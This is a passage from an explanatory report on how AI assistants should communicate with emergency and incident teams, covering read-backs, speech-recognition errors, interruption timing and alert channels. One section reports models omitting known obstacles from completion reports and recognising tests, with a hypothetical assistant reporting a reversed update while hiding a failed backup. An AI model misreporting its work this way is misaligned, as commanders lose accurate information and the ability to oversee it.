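The number of open loops is a bigger problem. At the rates that Calder and colleagues recorded, an average resuscitation of 24 minutes contained about 32 requests and five read-backs. An assistant that spoke up about every request without a read-back would interrupt 27 times, more than once a minute. The team presumably carries out most of those requests anyway. The assistant should therefore keep a list of open loops but raise only those where a missed or misheard order could do serious harm, starting with drug orders.

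### Speech recognition in a noisy room

Resuscitation staff interviewed by Calder and colleagues complained of too much noise, too many people and too much distraction. A microphone above the bed picks up that noise, along with alarms and people talking over one another. Masks muffle voices, and accents vary. English was a second language for six of the ten leaders in the veterinary trial. Orders may also be incomplete, as were some of the drug orders people shouted into the room in the student simulations.

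Most of the harm from mishearing comes from small words. Missing the "point" in "point two" makes the number ten times larger, and "fifteen" is easily confused with "fifty". People make these mistakes too, but a person who half hears a number usually knows it and looks puzzled. Speech-recognition software can turn the same unclear sound into a clean line of text, and the next person or program to read it can't tell that the number was unclear unless the software also passes on a measure of its confidence.

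Context can make this worse. Speech recognition generally uses both the sound and which words are likely to come next, which usually helps in a noisy room. But 0.2 mg is a much more likely dose for this girl than 2 mg. If the software has her weight and the guideline, it might transcribe the leader's "two milligrams" as "point two milligrams", removing from the transcript the error the assistant is meant to catch. The assistant then reads back "0.2 milligrams", the leader hears a sensible dose and agrees, and Maria, who heard the original order, draws up 2 mg.

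As a safeguard, the AI can transcribe the dose without using the patient's details, and only then compare it with the expected dose. When an order is unclear, it can also ask for just the missing part, as in "Adrenaline, what dose?". This takes about two seconds and is safer than guessing the most likely number.

### Answering an order meant for someone else

A person who hears "can you write that down?" can usually see whom the speaker is looking at, but the AI assistant can't. If it answers "recorded", the nurse who keeps the record may reasonably stop writing, even if the assistant has recorded only half of what she would have.

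The 2 mg order could go wrong in a similar way. The leader says it to nobody in particular, and the assistant, following its instructions to repeat orders, replies "adrenaline, two milligrams". The leader hears a proper check-back and assumes someone is drawing up the drug. But the assistant can't handle drugs, and Maria, who also heard the reply, may think a colleague has it. Without the assistant, the leader might have noticed the silence and asked again.

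The assistant should give a check-back only for jobs it can do itself. If it repeats any other order, it should make clear that the order still needs a person, for example by saying "Adrenaline ordered, nobody has taken it yet." Giving the assistant a distinctive name also helps, because the leader can use the name when an order is for the assistant, and the assistant can assume that all other orders are for people.

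In an outage, two parties may carry out the same order. If the commander says "restart the second server" on a call where both an engineer and the assistant have access to it, both may restart it, and the later restart may interrupt the recovery from the earlier one. The assistant should ask who will restart the server before it acts, unless the commander has already named one of them.

### Working without gaze or gesture

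Some trainers blindfold the leader so that the team has to put everything into words. Walesby and colleagues tested this in a small randomised trial in which ten teams of four, each led by a vet, treated a dog manikin in cardiac arrest. Every team did four exercises, and six of the leaders wore a blindfold in the third. A reviewer who didn't know which leaders had been blindfolded counted the complete loops in the second and fourth exercises, when all the leaders could see.

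| | Before (second exercise) | After (fourth exercise) |
|---|---|---|
| Teams whose leader had worn a blindfold | 5.5 complete loops | 9.5 |
| Other teams | 5 | 6.5 |

These are medians over five minutes, and the difference afterwards was statistically significant. Nobody had taught the teams closed-loop communication, so the blindfold seems to have prompted them to do something they already could. However, the trial was very small, one person did all the counting, and the fourth exercise measured only the immediate effect. The teams also didn't start compressions any sooner. Part of the change was that people talked more. The share of answered orders that the leader then confirmed rose from 37% to 55% in the blindfold teams, but it also rose from 42% to 50% in the others.

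An assistant with only a microphone can never see the team, like the blindfolded leader in the trial. The trial suggests that a team can adapt by saying more aloud, and perhaps that one rehearsal is enough to start. But a blindfold is an obvious reminder that the leader can't see. A loudspeaker gives no such reminder, and people who hear a machine speak fluently may forget that it can't see them nod. It would make sense to rehearse with the assistant and have it tell the team afterwards which orders got no reply that it could hear.

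Cameras would solve part of the problem by showing who is holding the syringe, but the assistant would still have to address people by name.

### Reporting a job as done when it was blocked

A commander can rely on a report of completion only if it accurately describes what happened, and AI models sometimes leave out problems they ran into. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's summary, which describes the models as more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting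 their work".

These tests involved ordinary computer work and compared newer models with an earlier one, so they don't show how often an assistant would do this in an emergency. It is still worrying that the newer models did worse, because this fault may not disappear as models improve. Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes it harder to know whether good behaviour in a rehearsal will carry over to a real outage.

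Suppose the online shop's commander approves reversing the update, provided the assistant copies the customers' orders first. The copy fails because the disk is full. The assistant reverses the update anyway and reports "update reversed, payments working". Both statements are true, but the report leaves out the failed copy, so the commander will assure the company that no orders are at risk.

OpenAI found that giving Codex, its coding agent, extra instructions substantially reduced the omissions. A company could require each completion report to cover what the assistant was asked to do, what it did, what it skipped and what obstacles it met. A report such as "Not reversed. The order copy failed because the disk is full" is hardly longer than the misleading version.

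Relying on instructions alone would be unwise, because the model that left out the obstacle also fills in the report. The completion report for an important change should include evidence from another source, such as a count of the copied orders or a successful test payment. The equivalent at the bedside is the empty syringe, or at least Maria's word that she has given the drug.

### Which messages need a full loop

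The obvious objection to all this is that a team that repeats everything will have no time to do anything. The figures from Calder and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the cost. Their teams had about 7.4 exchanges a minute, and 18.3% of those were requests:

7.4 × 0.183 ≈ 1.35 requests a minute

If every request got a check-back and a confirmation, the team would add two utterances per request, or about 2.7 a minute. They would talk roughly a third more, in a room where staff already complain about noise. The extra talk is a bigger problem on a fire radio, because two people generally can't use a channel at once and a crew in trouble may be waiting to speak.

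There is some evidence that closed-loop communication can slow treatment. Prakash and colleagues cite a study of "action-linked communication", in which teams use standard phrases tied to particular actions. Compared with closed-loop communication, it shortened the pauses in compressions around shocks, rhythm checks and airway procedures, without adding to mental workload. Prakash and colleagues conclude that closed loops suit jobs such as preparing drugs, while a plain order is better for starting compressions, where a few seconds matter.

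This seems right, probably because people can confirm some actions by sight. When the leader says "back on the chest", everyone can see within a second whether compressions have started. But nobody at the foot of the bed can see whether a syringe holds 2 mL or 0.2 mL of a clear liquid. A full loop is most useful when the message contains a detail that people could mishear, the result is hard to see, and a mistake is hard to reverse.

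| Message | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "Rhythm check in ten seconds" (from the assistant) | No reply |
| "Restart compressions" | The order alone, since everyone can see the result |
| "Start a three-minute timer" (to the assistant) | A check-back with the number |
| "Adrenaline, 0.2 milligrams" | All four steps |
| "Six minutes of air left, four to get out" | A check-back with both numbers, then the commander's decision |
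| "Reverse the update" | All four steps, with independent evidence of the result |
| "Change nothing" | A check-back from everyone who can make changes |

The last of these is an exception to the rule about naming one person. If three engineers and the assistant can all change the servers, a single "understood" accounts for only one of them. The assistant can track the replies and tell the commander who hasn't answered. It should also answer for itself, in words that show what it has understood: "No changes from me. I'm still reading the logs."

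## When an AI should interrupt

Much of what an AI assistant says in an emergency will be an interruption, an unrequested message that takes someone's attention from their current task. An assistant can be right about a dose but mention it at a bad moment, such as when the leader is deciding whether the girl's heart rhythm has changed. But if it waits, Maria may inject the drug before it speaks.

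### What an interruption costs

People who stop in the middle of a task need time to pick it up again. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) note that researchers usually treat this delay, the resumption lag, as the main drawback of leaving a task. A fire commander who stops to answer a question while working out which crew is closest to the stairs has to work it out again afterward, and by then the crews may have moved.

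It is worse when an interruption makes someone forget a step. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew whose checklist was interrupted before they left Detroit. An air traffic controller had called with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew never returned to the checklist and took off without setting the wing flaps properly. They mistook the trouble that followed for windshear, perhaps because the controller had just mentioned it, and crashed. The controller had good reason to call, which shows that even a useful message can do serious damage.

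McFarlane cites a 1997 study in which interruptions improved performance on some tasks but reduced it on complex ones. Earlier research gave weak evidence that an interruption does more harm when it is complicated or resembles the task it interrupts. If so, a bad time to tell Maria a number is while she is measuring out a different drug.

### Four ways to time an interruption

McFarlane distinguishes four methods by who or what determines the moment:

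| Method | How it works | In the girl's cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The message arrives as soon as the machine has it | "Dr Okafor, 0.2 milligrams, not two" |
| Negotiated | The machine announces that it has a message, and the person decides when to take it | "Dr Okafor, a question about potassium when you're ready" |
| Mediated | A go-between, such as another program, judges when the person can take it | Software holds the message until the doctor has placed the breathing tube |
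| Scheduled | Messages arrive only at agreed times | The assistant gives a short update after every rhythm check |

McFarlane tested the methods on 36 people playing a computer game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to bounce falling people to safety. A matching task repeatedly interrupted the game and hid it while it kept running. Players were most accurate in the game when they could negotiate the interruptions, but they were slow to start the matching tasks and left more of them undone. With immediate interruptions, they started the matching tasks soonest but made more mistakes in them. McFarlane concludes that negotiation is the best method overall, but that immediate interruption is better when small differences in timing are critical.

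The order for 2 mg is clearly one of those exceptions, but most of what an assistant has to say during a cardiac arrest isn't. The experiment is only a rough guide because its two tasks were unrelated. A message about the patient may be easier to absorb than an unrelated one, or easier to confuse with the current task.

Scheduled interruptions led to the least accurate play. They might work better in a resuscitation, where the team already pauses compressions every two minutes to check the heart rhythm. During the check, the leader has only a few seconds to read the monitor and decide whether to give a shock, so the best moment to interrupt is probably just afterwards, once someone has restarted compressions.

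An assistant that decides when to interrupt is using mediation. McFarlane warns that this adds the job of supervising the mediator. When the assistant is silent, the leader can't easily tell whether it is holding back a message or has noticed nothing.

### Speaking now or waiting

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz described the basic trade-off in 1999. As Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, explain it, a program should weigh the benefit of contributing now against the possibility that waiting will bring a better moment. This can be turned into a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the message is right. Speaking now is worth *p* times the benefit of the message now, minus the cost of interrupting now. Waiting is worth *p* times the benefit at the next natural pause, minus the cost of interrupting then. The assistant should therefore speak now if:

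*p* × (benefit now − benefit at the next pause) > extra cost of speaking now

The numbers in the examples below are invented, and the units are arbitrary. For the tenfold dose, suppose the assistant is 90% sure it heard the order correctly. A correction is worth 100 now but nothing at the next pause, because Maria will have given the drug by then. Interrupting does 4 more units of harm than waiting.

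0.9 × (100 − 0) = 90

Since 90 is far more than 4, the assistant should speak. Now suppose the order was correct, but the next dose of adrenaline is slightly late and a rhythm check is due in 20 seconds. The assistant is 95% sure the dose is late, and a reminder is worth 6 now and 5.5 at the check.

0.95 × (6 − 5.5) = 0.475

This is well below 4, so the assistant should wait, even though it is more confident about the late dose than it was about the wrong dose.

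The rule depends on how much value a message loses by waiting, which is different from how important it is. Suppose the fire commander has just started a 15-second radio message to another crew when the assistant notices that a firefighter is low on air. The warning is worth 100 now and 97 in 15 seconds, because the firefighter still has about two minutes to spare. Talking over the commander could make the other crew miss its orders, which counts as a loss of 10. If the air estimate has a 90% chance of being right, speaking now gains only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the assistant should let the commander finish. If the commander is still talking when the firefighter has only 30 seconds to spare, waiting might lose 60, so the gain from interrupting rises to 0.9 × 60 = 54 and the assistant should speak. The assistant therefore has to repeat the calculation while it waits.

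Nobody can measure these values during an emergency. A hospital could set them in advance for each kind of message, and rough figures would often be good enough. For example, the decision to correct the dose would be the same if the benefit were a tenth as large.

The rule also ignores the harm a wrong message does if someone believes it. It assumes that a pause is coming and that the team hasn't noticed the problem. If Maria is already asking "two milligrams, for a 20-kilo child?", the assistant can add very little by saying the same thing.

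### Why most alerts about rare errors are false

The chance that an alert is right can be much lower than the accuracy of the detector behind it. Suppose that one order in 100 is wrong, and that a detector classifies 95% of wrong orders and 95% of correct orders properly. Out of 10,000 orders:

| | Wrong orders | Correct orders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 9,900 |
| Alerts | 95 | 495 |

95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

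About five alerts in six are false, because correct orders are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than all the wrong orders do. Because of this base-rate problem, it would be a serious mistake to use 0.95 in this detector's timing rule instead of 0.16, the probability that an alert is correct.

With a tenfold dose, the assistant should still speak, because 0.16 × 100 = 16, which is more than 4. But the rule covers only one message at a time, and false alarms also affect how people treat later messages. In their analysis of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley discuss operators who neglect or switch off systems that raise too many false alarms. The Ottawa observers recorded roughly 32 requests per resuscitation. If this detector checked every request, it would raise about two alerts per case, but only about one case in four would contain a true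 alert. A nurse could easily work through several cardiac arrests without hearing a true alert.

Even if the detector caught all 100 wrong orders, the share of true alerts would rise only to 17%. If it instead cut its false alarms from 5% of correct orders to 0.5%, the share would rise to about 66%. This may be achievable for drug doses, because the check is simple arithmetic and most of the errors would come from mishearing or a wrong weight. The assistant can also raise the share by speaking up only about large errors, because a dose ten times too high is much more likely to be a real mistake than one 10% above the guideline, which could easily come from rounding.

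### Test results that arrive as the heart stops

Crisis teams already get interruptions they haven't asked for. Rizkalla, Garcia-Jorda and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of clinical result acquisition and interpretation on task performance*, analysed videos of 40 paediatric teams, each treating one simulated cardiac arrest before a day of team training and one after. Seconds before the child's heart stopped, new blood or X-ray results arrived on paper or by phone. The results seemed important, but reading them properly would not have changed the immediate treatment.

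| Median time in seconds | Phone, before training | Paper, before training | Phone, after training | Paper, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing with the results | 33 | 17.5 | 40 | 13 |
| Until CPR started | 49 | 54 | 24 | 22 |
| Until the first shock | 147 | 177 | 110 | 109.5 |

Teams took longer to deal with a phone call than with results on paper, but those that got a call did not start CPR or give a shock significantly later. Whether the leader got involved with the results also made no significant difference. At first sight, this suggests that a half-minute interruption does little harm.

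However, every team was interrupted, so the study can't show how quickly the teams would have acted if nobody had called. The leaders were also trainees, and the choice between phone and paper wasn't random. Before training, both groups typically missed the 30-second target for starting CPR, but it's unclear whether the interruption contributed.

The most useful result for designers is that, after training, 13 of 17 leaders stayed out of the phone calls, while 20 of 23 got involved with paper results. A team can therefore take in a slow message without the leader's attention if someone else is free. An AI assistant could likewise give a routine laboratory result to the nurse who keeps the record and tell the leader only if the result changes the treatment.

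### How well current agents choose their moment

Wang and colleagues built PITCH, a test of whether AI models join a group conversation at the right time. They had 89 people hold 35 typed discussions, in groups of two to four, about research or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped them and marked when each would have been welcome. Fifteen models had to choose when to send the same messages. In the realistic version of the test, the models received the conversation one turn at a time and couldn't take back a decision to speak. The researchers also gave this version to people who had not taken part in the discussions.

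| | Matched a participant's ideal moment | Fell within a participant's acceptable window | Came too early for every participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| Outsiders, deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| Models, seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | Rarely |

The models did nearly as well as the outsiders, and the best model matched an ideal moment only 32.8% of the time, so the task is hard for anyone who can't see what comes next. In the model reasoning that Wang and colleagues could read, 92.8% of the justifications for speaking argued that the message was relevant, and only 0.14% explicitly considered waiting. The models were leaving out half of Horvitz's trade-off. Designers can at least make an assistant assess separately, before it speaks, what the team will lose if the message waits for the next pause.

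A reminder about the next rhythm check is a nuisance if it comes too early. But once the leader has ordered the tenfold dose, a warning can hardly come too early. The results are therefore a reason to restrict routine messages, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a model can interrupt for an obvious danger.

*Jarvis* (Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that speaks aloud in video meetings. The agent reads a document beforehand and listens for people who misstate a fact or can't find one. It normally waits until the problem has come up in two turns without anyone fixing it, then either speaks after two seconds of silence or raises a virtual hand and waits for permission.

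In artificial conversations with planted problems, Jarvis responded to 91% of unanswered questions and 77% of uncorrected errors, and it stayed silent in 97% of cases where the speakers resolved the problem themselves. Its silence depended on the parts of the system that give people time to correct themselves. When Oh and colleagues removed those parts, Jarvis spoke before the correction 80% of the time.

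They then tried Jarvis in live meetings with 23 participants. It intervened 164 times, 85% of them within two turns of the problem, and its comments were at least partly correct in all but one case. But it acted on only 62% of the errors the researchers had planted, and participants corrected another 12% first. Missing a quarter of the errors might be acceptable in a meeting about a research paper, but not when the errors are in drug doses.

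Participants found the raised hand less intrusive. Ten preferred it, five preferred an agent that just spoke, and eight said it depended. Jarvis typically waited 6.5 seconds for permission, but in a tenth of cases it waited more than 50 seconds, and nine messages expired after a minute because nobody called on it. Waiting two turns can also take too long. At the 7.4 exchanges a minute recorded in Ottawa, two turns would take about 16 seconds, and Maria may start injecting the drug in that time.

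In the third test, *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,244 moments from software discussions, meetings and synthetic group chats, and labelled half as moments to speak and half as moments to stay silent. Its system first looks for a specific problem, such as a forgotten constraint or an argument that keeps repeating itself, and speaks only if it finds one that the group isn't already fixing. With GPT-5.4, an ordinary chat set-up replied at every moment that called for silence, while the ProACT system replied at 39.3% of them.

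That is a big improvement on a very weak baseline. Another AI model scored the test and judged many of those replies acceptable anyway. But half the moments in the test needed a message, and a much smaller share would in an emergency. An assistant that spoke up after 39.3% of a resuscitation team's exchanges would talk nearly three times a minute, mostly when the team needed nothing from it.

None of these tests closely resembles an emergency. The people were talking or typing, not counting compressions or filling syringes. Nobody was in command, and a late message did little harm. The typical message in PITCH was 67 words long, which would take nearly half a minute to say aloud. Participants in the Jarvis study most often named formal or high-stakes settings as places where they wouldn't want such an agent. The tests do show that current models need help from the surrounding software to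 hold a message back, and that fairly simple rules can provide much of that help.

### Protected moments and polite machines

Aviation protects its busiest moments with the "sterile cockpit" rule. In the United States, airline crews may not hold non-essential conversations or do non-essential work during taxiing, take-off, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet. A resuscitation team could apply a similar rule while placing a breathing tube and in the seconds around a shock, when the assistant would speak only about an immediate danger.

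The rule excludes messages based on their content, so it wouldn't have saved the crew in Detroit. New taxiing instructions are essential, and the controller would have called anyway. A crew also needs a way to recover from justified interruptions. After correcting the dose, the assistant could remind the leader where the team was: "Next rhythm check in 40 seconds." This adds a few words, but it may shorten the resumption lag and prevent a forgotten step.

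An automated aid's manners also seem to affect how well people perform with it. In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) gave 16 people an aid for handling alerts in a simulated aircraft. The polite version was patient and didn't interrupt, while the rude version interrupted people and hurried them along. Each version gave reliable advice either 60% or 80% of the time. *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (Guyton, 2021) reports that people did nearly as well with the polite aid at 60% as with the rude one at 80%.

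It would be unwise to rely on that result because, as Guyton points out, the sample was small. Guyton ran a larger experiment with 208 students, who either dispatched taxis or chose targets in a simulated battle. They trusted the polite aid more on some measures, but in certain conditions they performed better with the rude one. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), which seems to cover the same experiment, suggests that this was because the rude aid made people rely on it more, which helped when it was most capable. The rude aid also raised their workload and lowered their self-confidence.

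A pushy assistant is a poor choice for a crisis team, even when it improves performance, because people would be more likely to obey it when it is wrong. Being polite in an emergency mostly means waiting for people to finish and not repeating what they already know. A polite assistant can leave out "please", which takes time, and can still speak up about a dangerous dose.

### A radio channel and a written channel

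The right time to interrupt also depends on who else has to listen. Everyone on a fire radio channel hears each message, whether or not it concerns them, and has to wait for it to end before speaking. The assistant should keep routine readings off the radio. With other messages, it should wait for the current exchange to end unless someone would be in danger by then.

Computer teams often use a written incident channel alongside a call. Oh and colleagues note that people can skim a chat message, put it off or ignore it, whereas a spoken one takes up time that everyone shares. Posting a message immediately therefore disrupts the team much less than saying it aloud, so the assistant can report that payments began to fail ten minutes after the update without waiting for a pause in the call. Wang and colleagues add that in threaded chat an agent can attach a late message to the part of the discussion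 it belongs to, which nobody can do on a radio.

But a message that is easy to ignore may go unread, and a commander who is busy on a call may miss a warning in the channel. If the assistant sees that an engineer is about to reverse the update without first copying the customers' orders, it should say so on the call, addressing the engineer by name, and leave the supporting detail in the channel.

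Even people with time to spare may not want frequent prompts. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use AI agents every day about the minutes they spend waiting for the agents to finish. The interviewees wanted help that stayed in the background and was easy to dismiss, and disliked the idea of suggestions that pop up and interrupt them. An outage commander waiting for a server to restart may look idle but be thinking about what to do next.

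### Timing rules for a crisis team

A team could start with five rules and adjust them after rehearsals:

1. Speak at once if waiting for the next natural pause would allow serious harm that someone could still prevent.
2. Hold everything else until the pause, combine it into one short message, and drop anything that is no longer true.
3. If a matter is important but has no fixed deadline, ask the commander for a moment.
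4. Give the message to the person who can act on it, and tell the commander if it changes the plan.
5. During a few procedures that the team has agreed on beforehand, speak only about immediate danger.

These rules work less well in some situations. For example, placing a breathing tube in a small child can take several attempts, so a protected period meant to last 20 seconds may go on for minutes. The assistant should then treat each gap between attempts as a pause. Otherwise, it might say nothing about an overdue dose for an entire cycle or more.

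Two urgent messages may also arrive together. At the house fire, the firefighter might have two minutes to spare when another crew reports that the stairs are about to give way. The assistant should begin with the message that will become useless first, here the one about the stairs. The firefighter will also need to know about the stairs before choosing a way out.

People may also talk over the assistant. Jarvis stops within about half a second when someone starts speaking, and if it has been talking for more than five seconds, it drops the rest of the message. That suits a meeting, but if a dose warning stops halfway, Maria may hear only the wrong number. The assistant should still stop, then check whether anyone has understood the correction and repeat it if they haven't.

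The hardest cases are unlikely disasters. If a command has a 5% chance of destroying the shop's only backup, the timing rule gives an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5, just enough to justify an interruption with a harm of 4. An assistant that spoke up every time would be wrong 19 times out of 20, and the engineers would soon stop listening. The company could set a minimum probability for spoken warnings and send less likely ones to the written channel. For commands that nobody can undo, the company would do better to require the engineer to confirm that a second backup exists, whether or not the assistant detects a problem.

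## How an AI should deliver a message by voice, screen or light

Once an AI assistant has decided when to deliver a message, it still has to choose a channel. It could speak its warning about the girl's dose through the loudspeaker, show it on a wall screen or send it to an earpiece that only the leader wears. Maria, who is filling the syringe, would hear the loudspeaker and might notice the screen, but she would not hear the earpiece.

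### Seven channels compared

| Channel | Who receives the message | Does it last? | Does it compete with speech? | Do others know about it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to the room | Everyone in earshot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private earpiece | The wearer | No | Yes, for the wearer | Only if the wearer reacts |
| Shared screen | Anyone who looks | Yes, until something replaces it | No | Yes, but nobody knows who has read it |
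| Headset display | The wearer | Yes | No, but it can cover part of the view | No |
| Light | Anyone who can see it | Only while it is lit | No | Yes, if they know what it means |
| Vibration | The wearer | No | No | No |
| Written chat | Members who open the channel | Yes, with the time | No | Yes |

People can hear a spoken message while watching the patient, but anyone who misses it has to ask for it again. A message on a screen stays available, but people may not look at it. For a drug dose, it makes sense to use both, so that the voice draws attention to the number and a wall screen keeps it visible.

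Researchers have tried speech, lights and displays with emergency staff, mostly in simulations. The table's entries for earpieces, vibration and chat are inferred from how those channels work.

### A crash cart that talks

A crash cart is the wheeled cabinet of drugs and equipment that a team brings to a cardiac arrest. Its layout varies between hospitals, so people often rummage through the drawers. In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) tested a robotic cart that directs people to the right drawer. Their 115 participants, including nurses and doctors in specialist training, were attending a two-day simulation event. In each of 12 sessions, a group of nine or ten spent 15 minutes treating a manikin representing a one-year-old boy whose heart stopped. Actors playing his relatives cried, shouted and interrupted with questions.

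Four sessions had a cart that spoke, four had one with blinking lights on its drawers, and four had an ordinary cart. Two hidden physician assistants operated the robotic cart from a tablet behind it. The speaking cart could ask which item someone wanted. The operator then looked the item up and pressed a button that made the cart say, for example, "Drawer 1".

Afterwards, participants rated six aspects of their workload.

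| Comparison | p value | Below the usual limit of .05? |
|---|---|---|
| All six ratings together, across the three carts | .086 | No |
| Effort, across the three carts | .006 | Yes |
| Effort, speech against lights | .021 | Yes |
| Effort, speech against an ordinary cart | .019 | Yes |
| Mental demand, across the three carts | .054 | No |
| Mental demand, speech against lights | .042 | Yes |
| Frustration, across the three carts | .154 | No |

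Tanjim and colleagues write in their abstract that speech significantly reduced both mental demand and effort compared with lights and with an ordinary cart. The data support this for effort, and that result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing six ratings, which lowers the significance threshold to .05 ÷ 6, or about .008. The claim about mental demand is too strong, because the three-way comparison just missed significance and they report a significant difference only between speech and lights.

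I am cautious even about the findings on effort. Only 45 people returned the workload survey, partly because they had just ten minutes between scenarios. They included 19 of the 39 people who used the talking cart but only 11 of the 38 who used the lights, and those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. The analysis also treated everyone's ratings as independent, although people in the same session went through the same emergency. Nobody measured whether the talking cart helped people find supplies faster.

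Frustration was slightly higher with the robotic carts, though the difference could easily be due to chance. It may be because people asked for items the cart didn't contain, and the cart had no way to tell them. One of the operators suggested adding a button for this. An AI assistant also needs a way to tell people it can't provide what they asked for, because people who get no answer may keep waiting.

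*Help or Hindrance* (2025), an earlier laboratory study from the same group, gives somewhat better evidence on workload. Tanjim, St. George and colleagues had 84 people work in small teams with three versions of the cart. Workload was lowest when the cart spoke the drawer numbers and used lights for medication reminders. It was higher when the cart used lights to indicate drawers and speech for the reminders, and highest when the cart gave no help. Because the two robotic versions differed in both respects, the study can't show which difference mattered. More than half of the participants also had no clinical background.

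The pilot sessions may be more useful to designers than the scores. The cart's prompt "Kindly open drawer 1" was too long, and people were already searching the drawers before it finished. The researchers shortened the prompt to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers. They also dropped alert sounds for these tasks because participants couldn't tell what the sounds were meant to recommend. Lights caught people's attention, but Tanjim and colleagues point out that a team can miss them if nobody is near the cart. A reminder light for the team leader therefore belongs where the leader already looks, such as beside the heart monitor.

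### What emergency staff want to see

A shared screen avoids adding to the noise, but reading it takes time. In *Evaluating a Shared Decision Support Tool for Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Arrest*, Rajic, Olanka and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype of the wall screen used in InterFACE-AR. Twenty emergency doctors and nurses stood 2.7 metres from it and answered 21 questions about a simulated arrest. They took about eight seconds per question and got 81% right. They found the child's weight in just over two seconds, but only half could correctly report the status of CPR, and only 55% could say how much of the current CPR cycle was left. Ten had trouble with the amount of information on display.

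The participants had never used the screen before, so training would probably help. But they had no patient to treat. A rhythm check should last only a few seconds, so a leader can't be expected to search a crowded screen during one.

Showing different people different information can reduce the clutter. For *Alignment Under Pressure* (2026), Segal, Nicoly and colleagues interviewed ten emergency care professionals and sketched their ideas for augmented-reality headsets as they talked. One doctor wanted the team's screen to show little more than the current step and the drug being given, while the leader's view would list every drug and when the patient received it. Seven of the ten worried that a headset would make it harder to hear colleagues or keep track of the room. One had worn Google Glass in an earlier study and found it "a little disorienting". Their worry is reasonable, although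 leaders who wore headsets in the InterFACE-AR trial scored no worse on leadership.

*Code Black* (Segal, Nicoly and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 emergency staff to redesign such a display in more detail. Half of them wanted timers at the edge of their view or in a fixed place away from the patient. A nurse practitioner wanted the two-minute compression timer to turn red after 90 seconds, to give the next person 30 seconds to get ready. A doctor suggested a flash every five minutes, because people become absorbed in one task and lose track of time.

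In a follow-up survey, 9 of 19 respondents ranked flashing colours first for a running timer, while 10 of 19 ranked a sound first for a finished timer. Interviewees warned that sounds would add noise and interfere with conversation. One doctor rejected spoken doses for fear of missing what a colleague was saying. Thirteen of 18 respondents wanted the calculation to stay visible on a dose display. In the girl's case, showing "20 kg × 0.01 mg/kg = 0.2 mg" would let the leader check the weight as well as the answer.

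Nobody in either study used a working headset, and people may want different things once they are busy with a patient. Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Usability, User Experience, and Technology Acceptance*, built one for leaders and medication nurses. Its timers flash yellow with ten seconds left and flash red rapidly with one second left. Doctors they surveyed beforehand had also asked to be notified whenever the nurse gave a drug. Ten clinicians tried the headset in a simulated arrest and liked it, but all ten had helped to refine the design, and the study didn't measure how well they treated the patient.

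### Alarm fatigue

The emergency staff had good reason to worry about noise. In adult intensive care, devices sound about 820 alarms per patient per day, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, and more than 80% of alarms need no clinical response. That is an alarm every 105 seconds on average:

24 × 60 × 60 ÷ 820 ≈ 105 seconds

Alarm fatigue is the loss of sensitivity that follows repeated needless alarms, and it makes staff respond late, badly or not at all. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes the most dangerous form as conditioned inattention. After thousands of needless alarms, staff assume without thinking that the next one is harmless too, rather than deciding to dismiss it.

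An assistant that chimes before each message uses a kind of signal that hospital staff have already learned to ignore. Speech can include a name and a fact, so the listener can learn what is wrong without looking up. But people would presumably learn to ignore a voice too if most of what it said required nothing of them.

*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* explains that, under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if someone should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. An assistant could apply roughly the same test before it speaks and leave everything else on the screen. A timer that flashes before each rhythm check would pass, since the team has something to do every time.

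### Whether to tell only the commander

With an earpiece, the assistant can correct Dr Okafor without the team or the girl's father hearing. This protects the leader's standing and lets everyone else concentrate on their own work. A leader may also find it easier to accept a private correction.

But Maria still thinks the order is 2 mg. She is filling the syringe, and the correction reaches her only if Dr Okafor hears it, believes it and passes it on. A private message also removes a safeguard against the assistant's own mistakes, because Maria can't correct what she doesn't hear. If the assistant mishears "point two" as "two" and questions the dose aloud, she can reply that she has already drawn up 0.2.

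Segal and colleagues note that individual displays, such as headsets, may similarly leave team members unsure what the others can see. They think the views can differ but should share some reference points, such as the patient's status and the team's priorities. If the leader suddenly changes the plan because of a private message, the rest of the team may not understand why.

The assistant should therefore choose between a private and a public message according to who is about to act on the wrong information. A suggestion that the leader consider a potassium problem can be private, because nobody will act on it until the leader decides. The dose correction has to be public because Maria is already acting on the order. Wording such as "Adrenaline is 0.2 milligrams" can remove much of the embarrassment, because it corrects the dose without calling anyone's order a mistake.

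In the outage, all the engineers should be able to read that the update is linked to the failed payments, or they may keep investigating the database. If the AI doubts that the commander has slept enough to continue, it is better to say so privately.

### A format for spoken messages

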